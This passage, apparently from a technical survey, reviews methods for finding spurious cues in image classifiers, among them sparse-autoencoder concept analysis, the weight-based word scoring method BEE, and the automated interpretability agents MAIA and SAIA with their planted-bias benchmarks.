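ConceptScope then uses frequency to decide which context concepts are biases. It averages each concept's activation over all images of the class and flags concepts whose average is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. In real-world datasets, it flagged an average of 2.45 concepts per class. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. Mannequins often wear necklaces, and many of the ice rinks in the scene collection SUN397 seem to be in New York.

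This rule compares a concept with other concepts in the same class but doesn't account for how often it appears in other classes. It could therefore flag blue sky for every kind of aircraft, although blue sky would not help a classifier tell one aircraft from another. Hair length could also be mistaken for a target concept for "blond", because the masks for the long-hair and blond-hair latents cover the same patches, so hiding either concept removes both.

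CLIP also has its own biases, which could make it treat a background as part of the object. To test this, the developers pasted 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP gave the birds over the ocean a higher similarity to "albatross" (0.281 against 0.252), but "ocean" scored at most 0.88 on the combined measure, while "seabird" scored at least 1.05. CLIP's bias was therefore too weak to make "ocean" a target concept, at least for this class.

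### Precision without a classifier

ConceptScope tested whether its latents track real attributes on six datasets with labels for objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions. For each attribute, it picked the latent that best matched the labels on training images and used that latent to predict the attribute in test images. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72, and the average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.76. Captions from two vision-language models reached F1 scores of 0.58 and 0.43. The captions were often right but too general, for example describing blond hair as "light-colored". But the latents had an advantage, because ConceptScope used labelled examples to choose the best match and the cut-off. A user searching for an unknown bias would not have those labels.

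The developers also compared ConceptScope with three error-based methods on Precision@10, the share of a group's ten most typical images that really belong to it. They used the same three correlation strengths in NICO++ as the FACTS study.

| Dataset | ConceptScope | ViG-Bias | FACTS | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| CelebA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| NICO++, 75% correlation | 72.9% | 60% | 55% | 24% |
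| NICO++, 90% correlation | 73.1% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 24% |
| NICO++, 95% correlation | 74% | 65% | 61% | 24% |

In *ViG-Bias*, the closest competitor, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) add a masking step to error-based methods. They use heatmaps to mask each image so that mainly the regions that influenced the classifier remain, then run Domino, FACTS or Bias-to-Text on the masked images. They first checked on CelebA that the heatmaps were useful. In portraits that break the usual pairing of hair colour and gender, the highlighted area overlapped more with the face than with the hair. Masking helps most when a cue occupies its own region of the image. It also depends on heatmaps, which Adebayo and colleagues found can highlight cues a model does not use.

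On NICO++, ConceptScope does clearly better than the other methods. Each class in the test set has 50 images for each of six backgrounds, so if ten images were picked at random, about 17% would match a given background on average. Domino is not far above that. But the methods solve different problems. Domino, FACTS and ViG-Bias have to infer the groups from a classifier's behaviour. ConceptScope takes the concepts it flagged in the other classes and retrieves the test images in which they are most active, so its score mainly measures how well a latent detects water or grass. The score would be the same if the classifier did not use backgrounds at all. It also barely changes as the correlation rises from 75% to 95%, although the bias in a trained model would normally grow.

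In a further experiment, which does involve classifiers, the developers split ImageNet's test images into four groups, depending on whether the target and bias concepts were more or less active than in an average training image of the class. Accuracy across 34 pretrained models tended to be highest when both concepts were strong, and lower when only the target concept was. This is consistent with the models relying on the bias concepts, but photographs with weaker context may also differ in other ways. The comparison also needs some images in which the usual context is weak, which the test set may lack.

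### Counting with a fixed vocabulary

An older way to describe a dataset starts from words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of web captions, after removing near-duplicates. SpLiCE looks for the shortest combination of these words that approximates CLIP's vector $z$ for an image:

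$$\min_{w \ge 0} \|w\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos(z,\, Cw) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

Here $C$ contains the word vectors, $w$ contains the weight of each word, and $\|w\|_0$ is the number of words with a weight above zero. In practice, SpLiCE solves an easier version of this problem and uses about 10 to 30 words per image. Averaging the weights over a class shows which words are associated with that class. In CIFAR-100, SpLiCE showed that "woman" and "swimwear" often occurred together, because many photographs of women show them in swimwear.

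Unlike the latents of an autoencoder, these concepts already have names and stay the same from one run to the next. However, the rebuilt vectors were not very similar to the originals, even though classifying images with them was almost as accurate. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE captures meaning but drops other information in CLIP's vectors. In their model of the problem, this other information includes lighting and camera angle, so a bias that depends on either would probably not appear among the words. A person also has to decide which of the words name a bias, a step that ConceptScope automates.

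### Do the same concepts return in the next run?

Retraining a sparse autoencoder from different random starting values can produce a different list of concepts. Choi, Lim and colleagues, a group that includes two of ConceptScope's developers, measured this in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) using activations from a smaller version of CLIP. Only about 4,000 of the 12,288 concept vectors in a standard autoencoder had close counterparts in the other runs (cosine similarity above 0.7).

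They suspected that the encoder was partly responsible, because it estimates all the latents in one step and the decoder then learns from those rough estimates. Their replacement searches for the best combination of concepts for each activation vector before it updates the concept vectors. It also penalises near-identical concepts that are active together. About 9,000 concept vectors then recurred, but training was slower. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, methods that gave more consistent results also recovered more of those concepts, with a correlation of 0.90, though recurrence does not prove that a concept is real.

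ConceptScope's own scores varied little across four autoencoders, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the F1 score and below 0.02 for Precision@10. These averages depend largely on common attributes, such as water or eyeglasses, which any run is likely to find. Rarer concepts may be less reliable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations, while unstable ones have little individual effect and respond mostly to rare triggers. Groups of unstable features often covered the same directions in every run but divided them up differently. A cue could therefore appear as one strong concept in one run and as several in the next, each too weak to be flagged.

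*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that stability also depends on how many features can be active at once. About 64% of features were stable when the limit was 64, 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. Statistics from a single run predicted, with an AUC of 0.869, which features were stable, so a developer may not have to train several autoencoders to find the doubtful concepts.

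A stable latent can still have the wrong name. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. They found the latents that best matched people's labels for the attribute, then checked whether these latents switched on or off when the attribute changed. The latents of larger autoencoders matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the change. A latent may match the label "striped belly" only because it responds to a habitat that striped birds share. ConceptScope's F1 scores measure the match with labels, so they do not rule this out.

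### BEE: comparing words with trained weights

Păduraru and colleagues object that methods based on data alone report correlations whether or not a model learns them, and can miss rare cues that a model does learn. Their method, BEE (called WASP in an earlier version), uses the weights of a single linear layer, often called a linear probe, trained on top of a fixed CLIP model. The layer has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class, which starts as CLIP's text vector for the class name. During training, the weights for "fire truck" can move towards anything that helps to identify photographs with that label, including firefighters.

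CLIP places words and images in the same space, so the trained weights $w_k^*$ can be compared with words. BEE gets its words by captioning the training images and extracting key phrases, then removes phrases that name a class. For each remaining phrase *c*, with CLIP vector $M(c)$, the score for class *k* is

$$s_{k,c} = w_k^{*\top} M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{*\top} M(c)$$

In an invented example with three classes, "firefighter" has a similarity of 0.30 to the weights for "fire truck", 0.01 to those for "lobster" and −0.02 to those for "peafowl", so its score for "fire truck" is 0.32. "Outdoors" has similarities of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20, in the same order, so its score is only 0.04. Because the formula subtracts the lowest similarity, a phrase close to hundreds of classes can still score high if it is far from just one. This could plausibly happen with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

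BEE sets a separate cut-off for each class. It sorts the scores, smooths them with a moving average, and draws a straight line from the highest to the lowest. It cuts the list where the curve falls furthest below this line. If the smoothed scores are 0.30, 0.28, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06, the line is at 0.204 at the third position, which is 0.084 above the curve. This is the largest gap, so BEE cuts there (the exact position also depends on the width of the moving average). The rule finds a bend in the curve but does not test whether the phrases above the cut-off affect any prediction.

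A high score may also come partly from CLIP. Its text vectors for "fire truck" and "firefighter" are probably similar before any training, and the formula uses the final weights, not the change in them. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally distinguish what the probe learned on the new dataset from what it inherited from CLIP. For someone auditing the finished classifier, the source of the association matters less than whether pictures of firefighters change the classifier's answers.

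### What the word list contains and leaves out

On datasets with annotated biases, the lists appear to match those biases. Phrases for landbirds in Waterbirds include "forest floor" and "bamboo forest", and those for waterbirds include "boat" and "lifeguard". Many of the top phrases for people who are not blond in CelebA contain the word "man".

ImageNet is harder, with 368,170 phrases remaining after filtering, compared with 294 for Waterbirds. For the smaller datasets, a language model removed phrases that named a class, with help from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For ImageNet, the researchers used WordNet alone and removed only words for broader or narrower categories than a class. An osprey is neither a kind of bald eagle nor a category that includes bald eagles, so "osprey" stayed on the list. It ranked second for "bald eagle", just behind "osprey flying" and ahead of "row of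 american flags".

The flags are a plausible spurious feature. The osprey is more likely on the list because it looks like an eagle. Similarly, "kettle" scores high for "coffeemaker", "sharpie" for "ballpoint pen", and "crochet squares" for "crossword". A classifier may well confuse these things, but not necessarily because they appeared together in its training photographs. Păduraru and colleagues say their experiments did not show a large-scale problem with class-related phrases, but their published lists contain enough of them that a person should check each list before calling its entries biases.

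The list also omits any cue that the captions don't mention, because such a cue gets no score. Bias-to-Text has the same limitation. The researchers add that CLIP's vectors may lose fine detail in the pixels, in which case the linear layer cannot learn a cue that depends on that detail, although a network trained directly on the images might.

### Firemen, newspapers and shrimp

The strongest evidence for BEE comes from three similar tests, including the one with peafowl and firemen. Each starts from a high-scoring phrase and uses images generated by FLUX.1-dev.

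| Animal | Added cue | Recognised without cue | Recognised with cue | Labelled as the absent class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | 93.4% "fire truck" |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% "crossword" |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% "American lobster" |

The classifier did not label the animal alone as the absent class in any of the three cases. With the peafowl, almost every error was the one BEE predicted. In the other two cases, the classifier gave more than half of all the pictures some third label, so clutter or the smaller size of the dog may explain much of the loss. Some of those labels may be reasonable. For example, ImageNet has a class for carbonara, which would be a fair answer for a plate of pasta.

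The test also depends on the pictures showing only what they are meant to show. The researchers checked by hand that the pictures matched the prompts. It is fairly easy to confirm that there is no fire truck behind a peafowl, but harder to be sure that a generated newspaper contains nothing like a crossword grid, or that a large generated shrimp does not look like a small lobster. Pictures of the dog with a different meal would help separate the effect of the shrimp from the effect of food in general.

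In a smaller check with pictures from ChatGPT-4o, the classifier recognised the peafowl in all 20 pictures of the bird alone but in only half of the 20 with a firefighter added, and it labelled the rest "fire truck". The researchers report the same result for a small set of real news photographs. The bias is therefore not specific to FLUX, but its size varies a lot with the pictures, since accuracy fell to 50% in one set and 5.3% in another. Three cases are also too few to show how many of the other phrases on BEE's lists would pass the same test.

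### From a linear probe to a fully trained network

Most deployed classifiers are not a linear layer on top of CLIP. BEE cannot compare words with the weights of an ordinary ResNet, because no text model shares the ResNet's activation space. It can only suggest cues that such a network may have learned from the same data. Păduraru and colleagues therefore tested more than 100 other ImageNet models on the peafowl and Bernese pictures.

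All of them recognised at least 99.8% of the peafowl without firemen. With firemen, accuracy ranged from 4.6% for AlexNet, a network from 2012, to 99.7% for a very large vision transformer. One ResNet-50 scored 30.1%, while another with newer training scored 80.1%. So the cue affects many networks, but the size of the effect depends heavily on training. The CLIP probe was a poor guide to that size, since only AlexNet scored lower than the probe on the peafowl and no model scored lower on the dogs. The results for the other models include only accuracy, so they do not show whether the errors were "fire truck".

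Six of the models allow a more direct comparison because each has two versions that start from the same pretrained network. In one version, only the last layer was trained on ImageNet, as in a linear probe, while in the other all layers were. The table gives the accuracy on pictures with the added cue.

| Network | Peafowl, last layer only | Peafowl, all layers | Bernese dog, last layer only | Bernese dog, all layers |
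|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-16GF | 78.3% | 99.6% | 90.7% | 78.2% |
| RegNetY-32GF | 97.2% | 99.6% | 85.6% | 71.5% |
| RegNetY-128GF | 90.8% | 99.6% | 96.9% | 67.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.2% | 88.9% | 84.6% | 59.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.4% | 92.1% | 72.5% | 93.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% | 86.4% |

Compared with a linear probe, training all layers made four of the six networks more accurate on the peafowl with firemen, but five of the six less accurate on the dogs with shrimp. Testing only a linear probe can therefore either overstate or understate the problem. The dog pictures are a less reliable test, because the fully trained RegNetY-128GF recognised only 54.4% of the dogs without shrimp, a lower share than with shrimp.

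Păduraru and colleagues defend the probe by citing earlier findings that a linear layer can usually separate core from spurious features in a network's last activations. A probe can therefore use or ignore either kind of feature, but a fully trained network may not give them the same weight as the probe does. BEE's lists are best used to choose which cues to test on the classifier that people will deploy.

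### Training without a single exception

To test BEE where error-based methods have nothing to work with, the researchers removed every counterexample from the training and validation images, such as waterbirds on land. They then used BEE's phrases to correct the classifier. For each phrase *b*, an added penalty grows when the phrase is closer to some classes than to others:

$$L(b) = \frac{\tau^2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[w_k^\top M(b) - \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j^\top M(b)\Big]^2$$

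Here $N$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ is a constant that CLIP uses to scale similarities. If "lake" has a similarity of 0.3 to the weights for "waterbird" and 0.1 to those for "landbird", the penalty pushes both towards 0.2, so that "lake" no longer favours either class.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images that do include counterexamples. Lg is a data-based method in which a language model proposes concepts from captions and CLIP measures how specific each concept is to each class.

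| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.2% | 9.6% |
| Group DRO | 38.9% | 8.1% |
| Penalty with random phrases | 46.6% | 9.4% |
| Penalty with Lg's phrases | 50.4% | 8.3% |
| Penalty with BEE's phrases | 57.9% | 10.4% |

Group DRO needs examples from the rare groups, so it did not help here. On Waterbirds, BEE's phrases did 11.3 points better than random phrases that passed the same filter, which is good evidence that they describe the bias. They also did better than Lg's phrases, which suggests that the weights provide information beyond what is in the data.

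On CelebA, the improvement over ordinary training was less than one point, within the reported variation between runs. The classifier still misclassified about nine in ten people in its worst group. This may be because CLIP's text vector for "man" captures only part of what distinguishes men from women in its image vectors, so a classifier can keep the penalty low and still use the rest.

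## Automated agents that run experiments on the model

BEE only lists possible biases, and its developers had to design the test with peafowl and firemen themselves. An automated agent also designs the tests. It is a program in which a language model chooses an experiment, runs it on the classifier and uses the scores to choose the next one.

As in the peafowl test, the experiments compare pictures with and without the suspected cue. A trained classifier gives the same picture the same score every time, so if two pictures differ only in the cue, the cue must cause any difference in their scores. But an instruction to move a suit from a garden to an office may also change who is wearing it.

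### From edited faces to captioned failures

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, used an image generator to change one characteristic of a face at a time and measured the effect on a smile classifier. Several characteristics changed its predictions, but the researchers had to choose which ones to vary. *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (2021) instead searched for a change that shifts the prediction, generated a series of pictures in which that change gradually progresses, and asked people to name what varied. Such a search has to rule out the attribute the classifier is meant to predict, because a competing method applied to a gender classifier returned gender as the answer.

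Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used a captioning model to describe the cue. They generated pictures from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and captioned those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. They then used each caption as a new prompt, measured whether the error rate rose, and cut the caption down to the words that affected it.

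| Error | Rate with plain prompt | Words added | Rate with added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly labelled "bee" | 0.0014% | on a flower | 0.72% |
| Crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" | 0.00047% | in a net | 1.73% |
| Persian cat labelled "snow leopard" | 0.00022% | green background | 0.0032% |

Bias-to-Text had also returned "flower" for ants misclassified as bees, so two methods that use different images point to the same cue. Generated flies were labelled "bee" about 500 times as often when they were on a flower, but that was still only about one fly in 140. In a check with 30 real photographs per search term, the number of flies labelled "bee" rose from zero to two when they were on a flower, and crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" rose from zero to four when they were in a net. Both changes are in the expected direction, but numbers this small could be due to chance.

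The search can find only what the generator tends to produce. It missed the effect of snow. When Wiles and colleagues tested snow themselves, it made "snow leopard" five times as likely as the green background did. The generator also made 9% of its crayfish blue, whereas about one in 10,000 is blue in nature. *LANCE* (2023) starts from real test images instead. A language model changes one aspect of an image's caption, and an image generator edits the picture to match.

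### MAIA chooses its own experiments

These systems follow the same steps every time. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) let GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, choose the steps. Their agent, MAIA, writes short Python programs that call tools to retrieve the 15 highest-scoring real images, generate new images, edit existing ones, and describe what a group of images has in common. A fresh copy of GPT-4V writes these descriptions without access to the earlier results, to limit confirmation bias.

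Most of the tests were on single units inside a network. For artificial units with a known correct description, human judges preferred MAIA's description in 73% of comparisons with MILAN, an older method that runs no experiments, and in 53% of comparisons with a human expert.

In one test of spurious features, Rott Shaham and colleagues used Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in which each breed appears with one type of background in the training images and another in the test images. They used a statistical filter to choose 50 of a network's 512 neural features. MAIA ran experiments on each and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. They then trained a new last layer on the same biased images, using only these 22 features.

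| Neural features used | Training images for selection | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 (original model) | Biased | 73.1% |
| 22 chosen at random from the 50 | Biased | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by the statistical filter | Biased | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | Biased | 83.7% |
| 22 chosen by the statistical filter | Balanced | 86.5% |

MAIA came close to what the filter achieved with balanced data. However, it had been told to look for robust features, which is a narrower task than finding an unknown bias. When asked to find biases in an ImageNet classifier, it found only broad categories of failure. Rott Shaham and colleagues also found that it sometimes drew conclusions from too few images, and that its tools made mistakes, such as removing the wrong object. They warn that MAIA may miss some of a model's biases.

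### SAIA adds a test of its own conclusion

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a successor to MAIA from a team that included several of MAIA's developers. SAIA has similar tools and a newer language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The user supplies a model and a target, such as "suit". SAIA proposes cues that might affect the model's score for the target, generates or edits pictures to test them, and revises its list until it reaches a conclusion.

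MAIA would stop there, but SAIA then tests the conclusion on new pictures. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for pictures that should score low. All 20 prompts include the target object, but only the first ten include the cue. An image generator produces the pictures, and the model under test scores them.

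If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA reports its conclusion. Li and colleagues set the required gap by trial. If the gap is too small, the language model uses the 20 pictures with their scores and the ten highest-scoring real images to write a new list of hypotheses, and the experiments start again. SAIA stops after at most ten rounds and returns the conclusion that best matched the scores. Most runs take two to four rounds. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and a full ten rounds cost about $3.

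### From office suits to men in suits

In a workshop poster, Li and colleagues describe SAIA's test of a suit detector that favours suits worn by men. SAIA looked at the highest-scoring real images and first tested black suits, but their scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.75. It then tested suits in corporate settings, which scored 0.83, 0.39 and 0.76, and concluded that the detector relied on such settings.

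The new pictures contradicted this, since some suits in corporate settings scored low and some elsewhere scored high. In the next round, SAIA tested the camera angle and then compared men with women. In that comparison, one picture scored 0.60 and two scored about 0.35. SAIA concluded that the detector relied on the wearer being male. In the final check, the pictures shown on the poster that should have scored high got 0.65 to 0.75, and those that should have scored low got 0.17 to 0.27.

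The image generator may have caused the first mistake. Li and colleagues found that it almost always drew a man when given the prompt "a person wearing a tie". If it also drew mostly men in offices, a test of how the classifier responds to offices would also have partly measured how it responds to men.

SAIA made a similar correction when it studied a teddy-bear detector. It first concluded that the detector relied on educational settings, but the pictures that should have scored high got 0.72, 0.78 and 0.41. Bears that a child was playing with scored highest, while classrooms without people scored only moderately. SAIA's next hypotheses were therefore about contact with a child.

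### How the 130 test models work

The suit and teddy-bear detectors belong to a benchmark of 130 models with 18 kinds of planted dependence. The planted cues include the object's colour or material, its setting, its state (such as an open umbrella), and the age or gender of a person who appears with it. About half of the models depend on age or gender, and half of those reverse a common association, for example by favouring suits worn by women.

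Li and colleagues did not train these models on biased data. They assembled each one from two existing programs. An object detector, Grounding DINO, looks for the target and produces a score $O(x)$ for image $x$. An attribute detector then checks for the planted cue. It is FairFace for age and gender, and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, for everything else. The final score is

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a random number from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if the object is absent} \\ O(x) & \text{if the object and the cue are present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if only the object is present} \end{cases}$$

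The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the dependence. With a bird detector that favours beaches, a bird that scores 0.8 on a beach scores 0.40 elsewhere if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 0.08 if $\alpha$ is 0.9.

The paper describes $\alpha$ inconsistently. The main text multiplies the score by $\alpha$ when the cue is missing, but also describes higher values as stronger dependence. Multiplying by an $\alpha$ of 0.9 would lower the bird's score only from 0.80 to 0.72. The formula with $1-\alpha$ comes from the poster by Li and colleagues and fits the results, since SAIA did better on the models with an $\alpha$ of 0.9 than on those with 0.5.

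### Predictiveness and the language-model judge

The main measure is the predictiveness score, which is the share of 20 generated images for which predictions based on a description are right. According to the description, ten of the images should score high and ten should score low. A threshold determines whether the model's actual scores count as high or low. If eight of the first ten score high and nine of the second ten score low, the predictiveness score is 17/20, or 0.85. A description unrelated to the model's behaviour would get about 0.5.

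SAIA's average rose over successive rounds at both strengths and approached the score of the correct descriptions. Some of this rise comes from SAIA's design, because it uses almost the same test to decide whether to keep a conclusion. To control for this, Li and colleagues ran ten separate MAIA-style agents on each model and kept the description with the highest predictiveness score. SAIA still did better, so revising a conclusion after it fails seems to help more than repeatedly starting from scratch.

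A predictive description can still name the wrong cue. If the suit detector responds to men and the generator draws men in most offices, "corporate settings" will predict many of the detector's scores. Li and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 compare the descriptions with the planted answer. For the stronger dependence, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description to those of the three rival methods in 59% to 62% of comparisons. This is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no difference. The comparison doesn't show how often SAIA's description was correct.

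Ten more models had two planted cues each. Five of them gave a full score only when both cues were present, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both cues in four of these five models, while the MAIA-style agent found both in none. In the other five, either cue was enough for a full score. SAIA found both cues in only one of these, one cue in another, and neither in the remaining three.

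Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one cue, but that can explain only one of the four failures. A more general problem is that changing one cue at a time reveals nothing when either cue alone is enough for a high score. Replacing a wooden bench on a beach with a metal one leaves the score unchanged, and so does moving the wooden bench to a city. SAIA concluded that this detector favoured traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, perhaps because such benches are often wooden.

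### Teachers in classrooms and pedestrians at crossings

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and a YOLOv8 object detector trained for autonomous driving. CLIP's score is an image's similarity to a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises teachers by conventional classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories. It also reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and on certain viewing angles to detect bikers.

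The researchers checked these conclusions on real photographs, selecting some with the reported cue and some without it. The table gives the average scores.

| Model and target | Generated, with cue | Generated, without cue | Real, with cue | Real, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
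| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All five differences have the expected sign. The gap for pedestrians is large enough to matter in a car. But real pedestrians away from a crosswalk may also be smaller, darker or partly hidden, and any of these could lower the score. SAIA's fuller description on the poster mentions people walking side-on at urban crossings, which combines a pose with a place. Pictures of the same person in the same pose, with and without the painted stripes, would separate the effect of the crosswalk from that of the pose.

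For CLIP, the gaps on real photographs are small. A lower similarity to "teacher" can lead to a wrong answer, depending on which other labels are available and how well they fit. Li and colleagues let users decide which dependences are harmful.

### What the assembled models cannot test

The benchmark plants only cues that a phrase can describe and an image generator can draw. SAIA needs both, so its results on these models are little evidence of how well it would find cues such as a faint watermark or the grain of a particular camera. The planted cues also follow a simple rule, whereas a trained network may combine many weak cues. And because an image without the target scores near zero, none of these models can make mistakes like labeling an empty bird feeder "hummingbird".

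The benchmark also does not measure false alarms, because all 130 models have a planted dependence. SAIA's instructions are to find one. They list broad types of bias, such as setting, age and gender, and give two examples: a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on a beach. White objects and beach settings are both among the planted cues.

A language model might guess some answers from the target alone, such as "men" for a tie detector. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which studies agents that explain the inner workings of models, warns that they may reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing. Testing on the models with reversed associations partly guards against this, because the obvious guess is wrong. SAIA's descriptions were less predictive for these models but still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues attribute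 the lower scores to the language model's prior associations. The image generator probably also contributes, because it has similar associations.

The researchers tested whether SAIA could still find a tie detector's bias towards men when the image generator was itself biased. They replaced "a person" in prompts with "a man" in a set share of cases, from 0% to 100%, and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the detector's bias at every setting, but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. In another test, they blanked half of the prompts, so that the generator produced unrelated pictures. SAIA ignored the bad pictures or changed its approach in 80% of these cases. However, these faults were obvious, such as a missing dog that the prompt had asked for, so the test doesn't show whether SAIA would notice subtler ones, such as a slight change in lighting.

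### Placebo edits and later systems

Alavi (2026) found in *Peel, Don't Whack* that image edits need a control, much as drug trials need a placebo, because a classifier's scores may change for reasons other than the cue being edited. His system, PEEL, can look for possible cues by comparing images the classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with images it gets right most confidently. It then edits a suspected cue and measures the change in the margin, the gap between the scores of the competing classes.

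At first, Alavi compared each edit with minor changes such as flipping the picture. By that standard, PEEL also confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one water background with another, because the images had been chosen for their extreme margins and almost any large edit makes an extreme margin less extreme. When he used placebo edits as the comparison instead, the false confirmations disappeared and all the first-round findings remained. SAIA and MAIA could run into the same problem when they edit the highest-scoring real images, since the score is likely to fall whatever the edit changes.

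PEEL was tested on networks that had learned their biases in training, and it identified the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. In an experiment with eight planted cues that could stand in for one another, changing one cue rarely changed the label, so a test based on labels found nothing in three of five runs. A test based on the margin found all eight cues.

Other recent systems choose experiments differently. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) varies a fixed set of factors, such as the position and orientation of simple shapes, and repeats the audit after each correction. This is more systematic than letting a language model choose, but it can find only biases that involve the listed factors. *AnyBottle* (2026) labels visual concepts with a compact version of MAIA whose language models run on the user's own computers. In 2024, Rott Shaham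 and colleagues had found that freely available models performed much worse than GPT-4V in this role.

SAIA uses a language model from 2024, and a newer one would probably choose better experiments. But the main obstacle in Alavi's tests was the image editor. Only 14% to 43% of the background edits that passed PEEL's automatic check had changed the type of background. On Waterbirds, retraining with generated edits raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 80.0%, while exact edits from a prepared library raised it to 93.5%. On CelebA, PEEL identified gender as the cue but could not produce usable edits of it, and worst-group accuracy did not improve.

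## Checking discovery methods against planted biases and human users

Alavi could tell that PEEL had found the right cue in Waterbirds because the dataset's makers had chosen the backgrounds themselves. Nobody knows an ordinary classifier's biases in advance, so researchers test discovery methods against four substitutes for that knowledge: attributes that a dataset's makers labelled, biases that researchers planted, people's judgements, and the measured effect of changing a cue. Each kind of evidence supports different claims about a bias.

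| Ground truth | The cue correlates with the class | The model depends on the cue | The dependence is unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated attribute | Yes | No | No |
| Planted bias | Yes, if planted in the training data | Only after a test of the finished model | The researchers decide this in advance |
| Human judgement | No | No | Yes, if the judges know the task |
| Effect of an intervention | No | Yes, if nothing else changes | No |

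Coloured digits make it easy to plant a bias and test for it. Vitry and colleagues gave each digit its own colour 95% of the time, and they could recolour any image to see whether the model's answer changed. The models in SAIA's benchmark have their biases written into their code, but a model that learns from data may ignore a planted correlation, so researchers have to test after training whether it uses the correlation. People can judge whether a dependence matters or, as the crowd workers for Salient ImageNet did, whether a feature belongs to an object, but they cannot tell from photographs alone what a model's output depends on.

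### When a correct finding counts as an error

Dataset makers choose which attributes to label before the classifier under test is trained, and the classifier may rely on something they didn't label. The concepts that Vitry and colleagues selected on CelebA only partly matched its gender labels. Either the method missed the bias or the classifier had learned a different one, and the labels are not enough to tell which.

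Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ran into this problem with SpRAy, a 2019 method that clusters a classifier's heatmaps. They expected it to separate CelebA portraits by gender, but it often grouped them by background colour. In microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, they expected groups that matched each hospital's colour cast, but SpRAy picked out images with a black bar across them. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue in the sample, so the classifier could have learned to use it. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bar or the background colour, so they could not check whether the classifier used either. If it did use the bar, the evaluation counted a correct discovery as a failure.

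Such a discovery adds nothing to Precision@10, but it would count as a mistake under a measure of false discoveries. The benchmark published with *GH-ESD* instead uses groups that experts defined from the failures of detection and segmentation models. The answers are therefore based on real errors, but experts can also overlook a group.

### SpotCheck: models with known blind spots

Counting false discoveries requires a model whose weaknesses are all known. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) built such models with a framework called SpotCheck. It calls an error slice a "blind spot".

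SpotCheck draws images that contain squares, rectangles, circles or text on a plain background. The shapes vary in size, colour and texture, and a ResNet-18 learns to predict whether a square is present. To create a blind spot, such as "images with a square and a circle", SpotCheck mislabels every training image that fits the description but keeps the correct labels on the test images.

Plumb and colleagues generated 100 combinations of dataset and model. Each dataset varied in six to eight features, and each model had one to three blind spots, each defined by five to seven features. The models were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them, so they could have had few weaknesses other than the planted ones.

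Because these blind spots come from wrong labels rather than a spurious cue, SpotCheck tests whether a method can find a group of failures, but not whether it can identify what a classifier relies on.

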